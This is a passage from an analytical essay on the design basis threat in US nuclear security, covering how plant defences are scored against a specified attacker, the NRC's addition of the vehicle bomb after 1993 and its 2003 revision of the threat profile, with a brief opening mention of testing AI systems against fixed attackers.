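# The design basis threat in nuclear security, attackers beyond it, and fixed threat scenarios for AI

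## What a design basis threat is and how a plant is measured against it

A design basis threat (DBT) is a written description of the attacker that a nuclear facility must be able to defeat. It specifies how many attackers to assume, their training, weapons, vehicles and tactics, and the help they may have from someone inside. A government authority writes the description, the company running the facility designs its barriers, alarms and guard force to match, and inspectors judge how well the defence would hold up against that attacker. In the United States, the authority is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear facilities. Its regulations have included DBTs since 1979, and it expects the companies it licenses, called licensees, to defend against them "with high assurance".

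An attacker who exceeds the description, or differs from it, is a beyond-design-basis threat. A plant may well stop such an attacker, but its licensee has not had to show that it can. Any defence tested against a specified adversary can pass every test and still have an unknown chance of stopping a different one. The same problem applies to AI systems, which developers have started to secure and test against specified attackers.

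### Two profiles, partly secret

US regulations contain two DBTs, both in 10 CFR 73.1, which covers the physical protection of nuclear plants and materials. One concerns radiological sabotage, a deliberate act against a facility that could endanger the public through radiation. The other concerns the theft or diversion of plutonium, uranium-233 or highly enriched uranium in "formula quantities", the highest of the regulation's three grades. According to the NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the sabotage DBT generally applies to power reactors and to Category I fuel cycle facilities, which handle the most sensitive material. The theft DBT generally applies only to the Category I facilities.

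The public wording of the sabotage and theft threats is nearly identical. Both assume well-trained attackers who are willing to kill or die, know what they are looking for and may come as one group or several. The attackers have automatic weapons, explosives, vehicles and an accomplice on the staff, who may only pass on information or may join the violence. Both threats also include an internal threat, a bomb in a land vehicle, a bomb in a waterborne vehicle and a cyber attack. They differ mainly in the attackers' goal, which affects the defence. Because thieves have to get out as well as in, while saboteurs only have to get in, the International Training Course's *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), teaching material from Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, treats a thief's route as a two-way journey.

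The Code of Federal Regulations exempts some kinds of facility from particular items on the list. For example, companies that store spent fuel under a general licence do not have to plan for the waterborne bomb.

The public text does not give the number of attackers, the weight of the bomb or the models of weapon. *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014), a report by the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which briefs the US Congress on policy, says that specifics such as weapons and ammunition are in classified "adversary characteristics documents". An adversary characteristic is one attribute in the profile, such as the number of attackers. *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), adds that the NRC also withholds plants' security plans and the results of its inspections and mock attacks. GAO found that the NRC has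 had difficulty answering people who doubt that the profile is demanding enough, because it cannot show them the profile.

The form of a complete DBT, however, is public. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which advises states on nuclear security, published a blank template at the back of its 2021 guide, *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*. The template has one column for armed adversaries and one for unarmed. The rows cover the number of people, their level of funding, their willingness to die (yes or no), the type and quantity of explosive, and various computer skills, including the ability to tamper with suppliers. A state protects the completed document because anyone who read it would know how much force an attack would need to exceed.

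All of this describes the section as it stood in July 2026. The NRC proposed changes to its security rules in June 2026 but had not made them final by 28 October. On that date, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) reported that the agency had completed its first major change to the reactor regulations under Executive Order 14300, which directs it to speed up licensing. That change was a separate rule on the evidence that reactor applicants may submit.

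### Neither a worst case nor an accident

A DBT is the NRC's judgement of what plants must be ready to defeat "to ensure adequate protection of public health and safety". GAO says explicitly that it is not the government's estimate of the worst attack that could happen, and larger or more capable attacks are possible.

The IAEA asks for a DBT to combine traits that could realistically occur together in one adversary, rather than every alarming trait that intelligence services have seen. If one known group has many members but little skill, and another consists of two experts, the DBT should include a large force of experts only if somebody could plausibly assemble one. The IAEA also advises authorities to consider credible capabilities that nobody has yet demonstrated, because a system designed only for known threats might fail against future ones.

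The name comes from safety engineering, where a design basis accident is one, such as a burst pipe, that engineers must show a plant can survive without endangering the public. Plants have similar design standards for natural hazards; CRS mentions hurricanes and earthquakes. The analogy is limited because attackers, unlike earthquakes, can study a plant's defences and choose the method they handle worst, or pick another plant. Geologists can also estimate from the record how often an earthquake of a given size will strike. Building a plant to withstand more than the design earthquake therefore gives fairly dependable protection against somewhat bigger ones, but extra protection beyond the design attacker may help a great deal or not at all, depending on what the next attacker brings.

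Redundant equipment also protects less well against deliberate attack than against accidental failure. Safety engineers often install two pumps where one would do, because both are unlikely to break down in the same hour, but attackers can set out to disable both. Security analysts therefore identify target sets, which are minimal groups of equipment that attackers must disable to cause radiological sabotage. In an invented example, a safety function survives as long as component A or component B works, and both depend on component C. A and B together form one target set, and C alone forms another. Guards have to keep at least one member of every target set working, which here means C and either A or B. If they do, they have defeated the attackers, even if a good deal of other equipment is wrecked.

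### Why regulators fix a profile

Instead of using a DBT, a regulator can prescribe the defences directly, for example by setting a minimum fence height or door thickness. Many regulators do this for less dangerous material. Inspectors can check these requirements quickly, but the IAEA's *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems at Nuclear Facilities*, published in July 2025, acknowledges that such checks reveal little about effectiveness. An inspector can confirm that a fence is the required height without knowing whether the defences as a whole would stop an attacker.

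Testing a plant's security requires a specified adversary, because a simulation or mock attack needs an opponent with a definite number of people and definite equipment. A plant told only to "defend against terrorists" would have no clear standard to pass or fail. Specifying the adversary also helps a company budget. A security manager can compare the price of a thicker wall with that of a faster response to a stated force, whereas an unlimited attacker would always justify hiring more guards. The IAEA's 2021 guide notes that a state may choose to design a new plant against a stronger adversary than the current assessment indicates, because upgrading a working plant later could cost more.

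A DBT also helps to treat companies fairly, because two licensees subject to the same DBT are measured against the same attacker, whoever inspects them, even though each designs its own defence for its site. The NRC (2007) turned requirements that it had earlier imposed by order into "generically applicable" ones, and the public can also comment on a generic rule, at least in outline.

The last reason for having a DBT is that it marks where the company's main duty ends and, by implication, where the state's begins. This division of labour is probably the DBT's least appreciated function and the one that causes most of the arguments.

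However, the IAEA says that a DBT demands more money and competence from both regulator and operator than a list of prescribed measures. It recommends that states consider using a DBT to protect against theft of the most sensitive nuclear material and sabotage with severe radiological consequences. For lesser cases, it offers a "representative threat statement", a less rigorous description that the regulator can keep to itself and use to write fixed requirements.

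### From threat assessment to profile

The IAEA's method has five steps. The state first assigns responsibilities. Its intelligence services, police, armed forces and nuclear regulator then pool what they know in a national threat assessment, which covers the motives, intentions and capabilities of possible adversaries but does not describe particular attacks. A designated authority develops the DBT from that assessment. The regulator then gives the DBT to operators, who turn it into attack scenarios for their own sites and design against those. Finally, the authorities keep the documents up to date. The IAEA's guide gives a review every 12 to 18 months as an example, with extra reviews after any event, at home or abroad, that changes the understanding of the threat.

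Most of the judgement goes into the third step. Officials first screen out adversaries who could not cause unacceptable radiological consequences, or who have neither the motive nor the intention to try. The IAEA says officials should hesitate to drop a highly capable group merely because it seems uninterested, and must not drop an adversary because existing defences would already stop it. If that adversary is not in the profile, the operator no longer has a reason to keep the defences and may later remove them.

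Officials next sort the remaining adversaries into types and give each type a believable set of attributes. They then adjust those attributes for policy reasons. They tend to assume greater capabilities when they want to be cautious or to reassure the public and neighbouring countries, but may assume lesser ones after weighing costs against benefits. After that, they tailor the profile to particular facilities based on location, design and local threats. They also consult other authorities and affected parties before one authority makes the final decision.

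By the end of this process, officials have altered the intelligence estimate behind the DBT to reflect how much protection a society wants and who should pay for it. The NRC has drawn criticism for making such adjustments when it selects its adversary characteristics. The adjustments aren't improper, but they mean that nobody can infer the level of danger directly from the DBT.

Under the IAEA's guidance, each state sets a level of attacker capability above which the state has the prime responsibility for protection and response, because an operator's resources might not be enough. The DBT must lie below that level. The label "beyond the design basis" therefore refers to who has to deal with an attack, and may not indicate how likely the attack is. A quite plausible attack could fall outside the DBT because a private guard force could not reasonably stop it.

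On paper, the state covers threats beyond the DBT in its own contingency plan, coordinates that plan with the operator's, and relies on whatever protection the plant's defences happen to provide. The operator may still have to help with the defence or with limiting the harm afterwards. Under the guide, authorities can also react to a sudden new threat without waiting for a revised DBT, for example by declaring a higher alert level that triggers extra measures agreed in advance. But a plant's success against its DBT is evidence only about the operator's part of this arrangement, so showing that the state's part exists and works would require separate evidence.

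### Detection, delay and response

Once the attacker is fixed, evaluators need a way to score a defence. The standard account, which the IAEA's 2025 guidance follows, gives a physical protection system three functions. Detection starts when a sensor or a guard notices something and ends when somebody has established the cause of the alarm. Its probability is accordingly a product: if a sensor picks up 95% of intruders and the person watching the screens judges 80% of those alarms correctly, the system detects 76% of intruders. Delay is the time that walls, doors and distance cost the attackers. Response is the work of the guards, and it has two measures of its own. The probability of interruption, $P_I$, is the chance that guards reach the attackers before they finish. The probability of neutralization, $P_N$, is the chance that guards who have reached them then stop them, whether by capturing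 or killing them or by driving them off. The effectiveness of the system along a given route is

$$P_E = P_I \times P_N$$

Only timely detection contributes to $P_I$. Guards respond only after an alarm, so an alarm helps only if the attackers still need more time to finish than the guards need to arrive. The International Training Course calls the last place on a route where this holds the critical detection point. Sensors beyond it add nothing to $P_I$. Delay before the first alarm, such as the time attackers spend getting through an unwatched wall, adds nothing either, because the guards are not yet on their way.

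A real site has many routes to the target, often hundreds according to the course. Analysts draw the site as a series of areas nested around the target, list the doors, gates and walls between them, and use software to evaluate the combinations. The site's score is the lowest $P_E$ of any route. If nine routes score 0.9 and one scores 0.4, the site scores 0.4, because analysts assume attackers will find the weakest route.

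### A worked example

The plant in this example and all its numbers are invented. Guards need 300 seconds to respond. Attackers must cross a fence, break through a wall, open a door and then complete a task at the target. Any detection happens at the start of a layer.

| Layer | Delay (s) | Chance of detection | Time attackers still need at the start of the layer (s) | Would an alarm here be timely? |
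|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 10 | 0.8 | 400 | Yes |
| Wall | 120 | 0.5 | 390 | Yes |
| Door | 90 | none | 270 | No |
| Final task | 180 | none | 180 | No |

Alarms at the fence and at the wall both leave the guards more than 300 seconds. The attackers escape timely detection only if both sensors miss them, so

$$P_I = 1 - (1 - 0.8)(1 - 0.5) = 0.9$$

If the guards win 90% of the fights they reach in time, then $P_E = 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. The critical detection point is the wall. Fitting a perfect sensor to the door would change nothing, since an alarm there leaves the guards only 270 seconds. Also adding 40 seconds of delay to the final task would make the door alarm timely, raising $P_I$ to 1 and $P_E$ to 0.9. Designers can use such calculations to decide which improvements are worth buying, and this is what the method does best.

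An attacker from outside the profile might have a way to get through the wall in 10 seconds instead of 120. The whole attack would then take 290 seconds, and even an alarm at the fence would come too late, although every sensor and guard performed exactly as before. $P_I$ would be zero, and so would $P_E$.

The score also drops abruptly. As the wall's delay shrinks from 120 seconds, the score stays at 0.81 until the delay is just above 30. Between 30 and 20 seconds, only the fence alarm is timely, and the score is 0.72. At 20 seconds it is zero. Real delays and response times vary, so the fuller version of the course's software gives each a mean and a spread, which would make the score fall steeply but not all at once. The simple calculation gives the same 0.81 to a plant whose wall holds for 31 seconds and one whose wall holds for 1,000. The time the guards have to spare, which another of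 the course's programs reports, is a more informative figure to put beside the score. With the 120-second wall, they have 100 seconds to spare after an alarm at the fence and 90 after one at the wall.

### How far to trust the formula

Multiplying the two chances of a miss assumes that the sensors fail independently. If whatever defeats the fence sensor tends to defeat the wall sensor too, $P_I$ could be as low as 0.8, and $P_E$ would then be 0.72.

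A deeper objection to the product is that $P_I$ and $P_N$ usually come from models of different attacks. Slides in the International Training Course describe the practice of calculating them in separate models and then multiplying them as "now-discredited", and keep it for teaching because it fits into a classroom. The formula is valid if $P_N$ means the probability of winning given that this particular interruption has happened. But the model for $P_I$ covers how many seconds attackers need to get past doors, while the course's crude model for $P_N$ uses numbers of fighters, weapons and arrival times and ignores how the attackers reached their positions.

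Practitioners therefore prefer scenario analysis. They write out a complete attack, including what each attacker does at each moment, then run it as a tabletop exercise, a computer simulation or a live mock attack to estimate $P_E$ directly. The IAEA describes the same approach in its 2025 guidance and uses path analysis mainly to find weak routes for building scenarios. This is surely an improvement, though it gives up some of the formula's apparent precision. A score like 0.81 is not reliable to the second decimal place, because many of the inputs come from expert judgement and, according to the guidance, budgets often allow too few explosives tests and mock attacks for a meaningful sample.

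Even with better modelling, a flawless programme of tests would provide evidence only about attackers within the DBT. Under the guidance, evaluators should develop scenarios that challenge a facility as hard as practicable within the scope of the DBT, and reviewers should check that each scenario stays within the capabilities the DBT specifies. This is a fair way to judge a licensee, because a company should not fail for losing to an attacker it had no duty to defeat.

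### What the score leaves open

A second invented calculation quantifies this. Suppose that 80% of all attempts on the plant come from attackers who fit the profile, and that the plant defeats 81% of those. Profile attackers then succeed in $0.8 \times 0.19 = 0.152$, or 15.2%, of all attempts. The other 20% of attempts come from attackers outside the profile. The plant's ordinary defences might stop anywhere from none to all of them, so successes from this group make up between 0 and 20% of all attempts. The score of 0.81 does not narrow this range. In total, between 15.2% and 35.2% of all attempts succeed.

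If the licensee now raises $P_E$ to 0.9, the measured part falls from 15.2% to 8%. The unmeasured part is still somewhere between 0 and 20%, and may well now be the larger of the two. Further spending on the profile attacker will reduce it only if a measure happens to work against other attackers as well.

The 80% figure is the least certain number in the calculation. No regulator has a count of attempts from which to derive it, and it can change. Attackers who learn that a plant is strong against one kind of assault have a reason to try another, and secrecy about the profile can hinder this but is unlikely to prevent it. Suppose the improvement to 0.9 has that effect and the share of attempts that fit the profile drops to 60%. Profile attackers now succeed in 6% of all attempts, the best measured result so far. But attackers outside the profile, whose success rate is unmeasured, could succeed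 in anywhere from 0 to 40% of all attempts, double the previous range.

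## The vehicle bomb, added after two events in 1993

Until 1994, the US design basis threat for power reactors did not include an attacker with a truck bomb. The NRC had considered such attackers repeatedly since the mid-1970s and each time decided against requiring permanent defences. It changed its mind within five months of two events in February 1993. Many of its staff papers from those years and the transcript of one of the commissioners' meetings are now public, so outsiders can check what the agency knew at each point and why it waited.

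### A team of three

The NRC does not publish the number of attackers in the profile, but Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a critic of the agency's security rules, says the figure for the 1990s is well known. In a 2010 article in Nuclear Engineering International, he put it at one team of three, helped by one "passive" insider who could describe the plant but would not join the assault. He added that the threat had barely changed since the 1970s.

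Lyman traces the profile to two conventional beliefs of the 1970s, that intelligence agencies would detect any conspiracy of more than a few people and that terrorists would not be willing to die for their cause. He cites no NRC document for either, so his account probably describes general opinion at the time better than the commissioners' own reasoning. If the first belief is true, a team of three is a sensible profile, because the police would arrest any larger group before it reached the plant. But this belief concerns the FBI as much as attackers, and no test of a plant's guards can check it. Events in 1983 had already given reason to doubt the second belief, when suicide bombers drove vehicles full of explosives into the US embassy and a Marine barracks in Beirut.

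The profile did not mention vehicles. *Review and Update of Options to Protect Against Malevolent Use of Vehicles* (Taylor, 1993) summarised the NRC's earlier debates for the commissioners and attached staff papers from 1986 and 1988. In the 1988 paper, the staff explained that the fence around a plant's protected area was meant to help guards detect intruders, not to keep them out. They did not read the profile as ruling out attackers who came by car or boat, but most plants had chain-link fences and gates that would not stop a vehicle.

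### What the NRC knew, and why it waited

According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Protection Against Malevolent Use of Vehicles at Nuclear Power Plants* (1994), the notice announcing the eventual rule, the first proposals for reactor security in the mid-1970s included barriers against ground vehicles, but the commissioners dropped them. The Beirut bombings reopened the question. The agency's *Information Notice No. 84-07* (1984) told licensees that they did not have to protect against vehicle bombs but advised them to review their gates and contingency plans. It also said that the agency was considering a change to the DBT and had begun to estimate the effects of a vehicle attack.

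Sandia National Laboratories reported on the effects of such bombs that same year. Paul Leventhal, president of the Nuclear Control Institute, an advocacy group, quoted the report's unclassified summary to the commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), as transcribed in *Briefing on Design Basis Threat Reevaluation* (1993). According to the summary, a fairly small charge close to a reactor's vital systems could do unacceptable damage, and a larger but still "reasonable sized" charge could do so from farther away than the protected area of most plants would keep it. The NRC therefore had good reason from 1984 to think that a truck bomb would work, but it doubted whether anyone would use one.

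In 1986 the NRC staff estimated that barriers at the gates would cost $100,000 to $200,000 per plant, and barriers around the whole perimeter $500,000 to $1 million. They recommended neither, arguing that guards with shoulder-fired weapons would limit what intruders could do after crashing through a fence, and that at most plants, structures built to withstand earthquakes and tornadoes would also withstand ramming. Both arguments concern a vehicle without a bomb. For bombs, the staff proposed contingency planning and waiting for advice from other agencies, and conceded that this could mean further delay. The agency had written to the president's national security adviser in July 1985, and the National Security Council did not reply until December 1987.

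The rules for changing existing plants also gave the NRC a reason to wait. The NRC can order a change regardless of cost if the public would otherwise lack adequate protection. In other cases, under its "backfit" rule, the change must improve safety substantially, and by enough to justify its cost. In 1988 the staff thought that new vehicle requirements might well fail the backfit test, because the threat had not changed. They had not yet estimated what full protection against a bomb would cost.

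After briefings from the CIA, the FBI and others, the commissioners left the DBT unchanged in June 1988, but they went further than their staff had recommended by requiring each licensee to have a plan for putting up temporary barriers, such as parked trucks, within 12 hours of a warning from the NRC. Taylor estimated that using the plan would cost each site $25,000 to $150,000 for barriers, plus about $4,000 a day. The plan depended entirely on a warning, and no plant had ever exercised it. A staff official told the commissioners in 1993 that inspectors had checked the plans and the letters promising vehicles, but not whether enough vehicles would arrive in time.

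In January 1991, the Nuclear Control Institute and the Committee to Bridge the Gap petitioned the NRC to change the DBT. The NRC refused that June, partly on the grounds that the United States had suffered only one truck bombing, in 1970. It added that there had been no other vehicle bombing in the Western Hemisphere, none outside areas of civil unrest and none against a nuclear activity. These reasons all relied on precedent, so a single attack could invalidate most of them.

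### February 1993

On 7 February 1993, a man drove through an open gate at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, crashed through the fences and the aluminium door of the turbine building, and stopped about 60 feet inside. He had no explosives. According to Leventhal, who drew on the NRC investigators' chronology, more than two hours passed before anyone checked for a bomb, and four and a half before experts ruled one out. Leventhal noted that the staff had no duty to consider a vehicle bomb, since the DBT did not include one. If he was right to link the delay to the DBT, leaving out the vehicle bomb had affected what people looked for during an emergency as well as what the company had built.

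The investigators found that NRC rules did not effectively address this way of getting in. They also found that the intruder's car had significantly affected how the security force responded, and that the NRC had never made clear what it expected guards to do about a vehicle.

On 26 February, a van bomb exploded in the public garage beneath the World Trade Center in New York. The NRC estimated its force at 500 to 1,500 pounds of TNT. Three days after the bombing, the commissioners told the NRC staff to re-evaluate the DBT for vehicle intrusions and vehicle bombs. By mid-April, Taylor had identified the weakness in the 12-hour plans. They relied on the intelligence agencies for warning, and there had been none before the New York bombing.

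At the meeting on 22 April, Leventhal asked the commissioners to approve an immediately effective rule before they went home. Commissioner James Curtiss asked why, by the same logic, plants would not also need defences against boats and aircraft. Leventhal said he would include boats. He said aircraft were harder to defend against, but he saw no reason for that to delay a cheap defence against trucks. Commissioner Kenneth Rogers worried that barriers could make a plant less safe by delaying fire engines.

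The chairman, Ivan Selin, was struck by how low the staff's cost estimates were. A perimeter that would stop vehicles would typically cost $300,000 to $400,000, and one that would also protect against a bomb $500,000 to $800,000. He thought Leventhal's basic argument, that the NRC should act because it easily could, was not far from reasonable. "By definition, a design basis threat is not intelligence," he said. Officials had to weigh the intelligence, the range of possible attacks and the cost of countering them together. This helps to explain why a threat could be more likely to be included in the design basis threat if it was cheap to defend against.

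### What the 1994 rule required

The industry's Nuclear Management and Resources Council (NUMARC, 1993) wrote in May to ask the NRC to wait while it reviewed whether plants needed vehicle protection. The commissioners nevertheless told their staff on 29 June to start work on a rule. They published a proposal in November and the final version on 1 August 1994. The rule took effect at the end of that month, 18 months after the order to re-evaluate.

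The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards complained that the proposal was rushed and lacked a quantitative risk assessment, although four of its members supported it. The NRC had proposed to give licensees 360 days to install the barriers, but extended this to 18 months after companies raised problems with equipment supplies, weather and planned shutdowns. This put the deadline in February 1996, three years after the events that prompted the rule.

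The rule added two threats to the sabotage DBT: a four-wheel-drive land vehicle that brings attackers and whatever they can carry close to a plant's vital areas, and a land vehicle bomb. Licensees did not have to plan for both at once. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff submitted the proposed rule, they explained that the option the commissioners chose in June 1993 was aimed mainly at intrusion, with some protection against bombs as a by-product.

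Every operating power reactor needed barriers that could stop the specified vehicle. The licensee then had to work out what the specified bomb would do if it exploded at the barrier. If vital equipment would not survive, the licensee could move the barrier outwards or add other protection. It could also propose an alternative that still gave "substantial protection" if it showed that full compliance was not worth the extra cost.

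The size of the bomb was secret, and the NRC adopted a larger one in 2003. The agency chose the original specification after examining several hundred vehicle bombings around the world over roughly the previous decade. It declined to assume that attackers might first blast a gap in the barrier and then drive through. It said that its threat assessment did not support that assumption, and that the first explosion would remove much of the surprise that makes a vehicle useful to attackers.

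The rest of the profile stayed the same. Some commenters on the proposal wanted the DBT to include more attackers, several teams, more than one insider, and boats. The NRC left these to a second phase of its review, and the staff sent the commissioners their recommendations in a classified paper in March 1994. The second phase seems to have changed little, since Lyman describes the vehicle bomb as one of the few changes to the profile before 2001. Meanwhile, many plants were failing mock attacks by the three attackers already in the profile.

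The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later loosened other security requirements. In *Changes to Nuclear Power Plant Security Requirements* (1997), it deleted some measures against insiders after looking for requirements that were redundant, ineffective or marginal to safety.

### Does the profile follow events?

The timing suggests that it does. By GAO's count in 2006, the NRC had revised the DBT twice, once after the events of 1993 and once after September 2001. But the agency knew before 1993 that terrorists used truck bombs against American targets abroad, that a chain-link fence would not stop one, and that the explosion could wreck vital equipment. The 1994 specification drew on several hundred bombings, most of which must have happened before the one in New York. The NRC could have written much the same bomb into the DBT years earlier. In 1989, it had already given licensees a protected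 description of a "design basis truck bomb" for use in their 12-hour plans.

The 1993 intrusion at Three Mile Island undermined the 1986 argument that armed guards would make up for a weak fence. After further analysis, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also concluded that a vehicle could give attackers advantages it had not previously considered, and that this alone justified barriers. Both findings concerned the defence, and the agency did not claim that a violent assault had become more likely.

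The World Trade Center bombing showed that a group could assemble a large vehicle bomb inside the United States, from materials on the open market, without anyone raising the alarm. The NRC had known this was possible but had judged it unlikely. Even after the bombing, it saw no sign of a vehicle threat to nuclear plants and still rated the current threat as low. It justified the rule as restoring a prudent margin between that threat and the DBT. So the bombing seems to have changed how much warning the agency expected and how willing it was to act as a precaution, more than what it knew about the damage a truck bomb could do.

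The NRC had serious reasons to wait. It argued that nobody can usefully estimate the probability of a terrorist attack, and that made-up numbers would mislead. Without probabilities, past attacks are one of the few checks on what officials put into a profile. Without that check, each addition can become an argument for the next, as Curtiss's question about boats and aircraft shows. New barriers also cost money and might, as Rogers feared, get in the way during an accident. The agencies responsible for knowing about terrorists were also telling the NRC that the danger was low.

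But the NRC had not held the rest of the profile to this standard. Its staff wrote in 1988 that the existing DBTs were "a prudent step in the absence of a known credible threat", and no terrorists had ever attacked a licensed US power reactor. The NRC therefore included the armed team as a matter of prudence but left out the truck bomb for lack of a precedent. A lack of precedents is also weak evidence about what attackers will do, since they may pick a method because nobody has prepared for it.

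The New York bombing also cast doubt on the assumption that attackers would come in a small team. By Lyman's account, that assumption rested on the belief that intelligence agencies would detect a larger conspiracy. If they could miss a conspiracy to build a truck bomb, they could presumably miss one involving more than a few gunmen. The NRC added the vehicle bomb to the design basis threat but kept the small team until 2003.

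## The revision of April 2003

For 19 months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC kept most of its 1990s profile, which by Lyman's account assumed three attackers. On 29 April 2003, it adopted a new profile with more attackers, a longer list of weapons and a larger vehicle bomb. The details are secret, but outsiders can follow how the NRC arrived at them through GAO's 2006 audit. For that audit, GAO compared successive drafts, read the commissioners' votes and interviewed three of the four commissioners who had voted.

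### From advisories to orders

The planners of the September attacks had originally considered nuclear plants among their targets. After the attacks, the NRC sent its licensees advisories, then issued orders, which directly change the terms of a licence and can take effect immediately. An order of 25 February 2002 required every operating power reactor to adopt "interim compensatory measures". These included preparations for large fires and explosions, which the NRC later required by rule. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve (2003), confirmed in a letter to Congressman Edward Markey that the order had also changed the vehicle threat. The NRC ordered separate interim measures at two fuel plants in August 2002 and tightened its rules on who may enter reactor sites in January 2003.

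Meanwhile, the NRC's threat assessment staff were revising the DBT. They sent the commissioners a secret paper on vehicle bombs in October 2002 and another on the remaining adversary characteristics in November. On 2 January 2003, they sent a draft to licensees, state governments and other federal agencies for comment, and in April they gave the commissioners their final recommendations. The NRC issued the DBT order on 29 April, along with orders that limited guards' working hours and increased their training.

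The Federal Register (2003) printed the DBT order without its secret attachment. Licensees had a year, until 29 April 2004, to submit new security plans, and six more months to carry them out in full. According to the NRC's *Power Reactor Security Requirements*, the agency finished approving the plans on 29 October 2004, the deadline for implementing them. Some licensees presumably built their new defences before they knew whether the NRC would accept their plans.

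The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, put the cost of all security improvements since September 2001 at over $1.2 billion, or about $18 million for each of the 65 sites. At the four sites that GAO visited, licensees had added cameras and patrols to detect attackers earlier, fences and blocked entrances to delay them, and bullet-resistant firing positions and extra officers to respond. To protect against the larger bomb, they had kept the old barrier and laid a second ring of concrete blocks or boulders farther out. Some of these measures went beyond the requirements. But because the plants had designed their security against the DBT, GAO concluded that their ability to stop an attack depended essentially on how closely the attack resembled the DBT.

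The advocacy group Public Citizen (2003) and a Californian environmental group asked a federal appeals court to review the NRC's use of an order, arguing that the agency had revised a regulation without the public notice and comment that the law requires. Meserve had already told Markey that only an order could change details that the law protects as secret. He pointed out that anyone could write to the agency, but independent critics, unlike the industry's security staff, were not authorised to see such details and would have been commenting on a draft they had not seen. Two days after the order, three advocacy groups issued the Committee to Bridge the Gap's *Nuclear Terrorism Experts Criticize NRC's 'Mini-Steps' on Reactor Security* (2003), which called the changes too small to protect against an attack on the scale of September 2001, but the groups could not cite the new numbers.

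### How the staff screened capabilities

The staff had begun to develop a standard screening procedure in 1999 to make their recommendations more consistent and predictable. They start from intelligence reports and immediately discard characteristics that are already in the profile. They also discard those that a foreign military would be more likely to use than a terrorist group, because NRC rules do not require plants to defend against enemy states.

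Suppose that insurgents in a country at civil war have used a certain tool to break into army posts. NRC staff would consider what type of group used it, particularly whether the group is transnational or active in the United States. They would also consider where it was used, because the NRC believes that terrorists in the United States would find it harder to keep an operation secret and supplied than terrorists in the middle of an insurgency. They would look at how often anyone has used the tool and whether it is for sale, openly or on the black market. Finally, they would consider the attackers' tactics, motive and target. GAO gives the Moscow theatre that Chechen rebels seized in October 2002 as an example of a less secure target. An army post's security is probably closer to a nuclear plant's than the theatre's was.

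The tool therefore does badly on group and location but well on target. GAO mentions no scoring system for resolving such a mixed result. The staff decide, sometimes after consulting intelligence agencies, and their office reviews the recommendation before it goes to the commissioners.

All these factors concern what somebody has already done, whereas the IAEA's later guidance also covers capabilities that nobody has demonstrated. For instance, the staff recommended against including attackers who enter a plant by air because they had found no significant use of that tactic against a fixed site. Anyone applying the same test a month before the September 2001 attacks would have found very few precedents for suicidal hijackers flying airliners into buildings. The procedure probably made the staff more consistent, but it could do little to help them anticipate a new method.

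### From terrorist cells to a number of attackers

The staff had almost no intelligence about plans to attack nuclear plants, so they looked at the size of the groups behind earlier terrorist attacks around the world. They recommended a number of attackers within the range of most known terrorist cells. They rejected a larger number because they thought a larger cell would be more likely to be detected before it could strike in the United States. They also concluded that several cells, like those of September 2001, would not necessarily all attack the same plant.

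This last conclusion affects how large a force the September attacks suggest. The plot involved 19 hijackers in four teams, three of five men and one of four. Counting a single team suggests a force of about five, while counting the whole plot suggests 19. (Neither is the NRC's figure, which is secret.) The hijackers did split up, as the staff could fairly point out, but each aircraft needed only a handful of men to seize it, whereas a plant with an armed guard force gives attackers a reason to concentrate. The words "not necessarily" also show only that a combined assault is uncertain, as is everything else in the profile.

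The argument about detection is a more cautious version of the 1970s belief behind the team of three, since the staff treated detection as a matter of degree. Suppose, again with an invented number, that each member of a plot has a 5% chance of giving it away, independently of the others. A plot of $n$ people then stays secret with probability $0.95^n$, which is 77% for five people and 38% for 19. The larger plot is about half as likely to stay secret, which makes it less likely to succeed but hardly justifies ignoring it, especially since 19 people had just succeeded.

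The evidence had another weakness. Officials at the Department of Energy (DOE) told GAO that they had trouble finding any terrorist activity equivalent to a ground assault on a fixed site such as a nuclear plant. Most of the known cells had formed for other purposes, and a bombing may need fewer people than an assault on a guarded plant. Intelligence and law enforcement officials had no information contradicting the NRC's number, but they stressed how uncertain the size of a future attack was. Congress evidently wanted the question reopened, because in the Energy Policy Act of 2005 it told the NRC to consider an attack by multiple coordinated teams with a large number of people.

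The staff reached some other figures differently. To set the size of a boat bomb, they considered the bombs terrorists had used on water, the limited payload of craft found near plants, and the likely damage. The size they chose was enough to wreck a plant's water intake, and a larger bomb would have done little more damage. To set the weight each attacker could carry, they relied on colleagues and contractors with security backgrounds, who weighed the value of extra equipment against the need to move quickly.

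### What the staff recommended and the commissioners approved

GAO lists the main changes to the profile, and its account of the January draft shows how the staff's position changed before the vote.

| Characteristic | Staff recommendation, April 2003 | Commissioners' decision |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | Increase to a number within the range of most known terrorist cells | Approved |
| Vehicle bomb | Increase, but to a smaller size than in the January draft | Approved |
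| Weapons | Longer list, without several weapons from the January draft | Approved after removing two more weapons |
| Insider | Passive or active, including a violent insider | Approved, with a provision that a programme to check employees' reliability can reduce the likelihood of an active insider |
| Weight carried by each attacker | A limit that reflects the need for speed | Reduced |

The commissioners' three changes all made the profile easier to defend against, as did the staff's changes to the bomb and the weapons between January and April. The new profile was still much harder to defend against than the old one, and the commissioners accepted most of what their staff proposed.

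Three commissioners supported the lower weight limit. They wrote that the staff's figure needed further study, for example on whether a heavier load would slow attackers enough to weaken the whole force. The staff had already taken speed into account, so the commissioners were doubting their staff's judgement, and they chose the limit that required less of the plants.

The commissioners' provision on insiders is more unusual, because it includes a defence in the description of the threat. To qualify, a licensee's programme had to include background checks and later reinvestigations, tests for substance abuse, psychological evaluations and a yearly review by a supervisor. Such a programme may well reduce the danger from employees. The commissioners let the strength of this defence determine how seriously a plant had to take the active insider, but they kept the active insider in the profile.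 The IAEA's guidance would now forbid dropping the active insider because of such a programme.

### Industry comments on the draft

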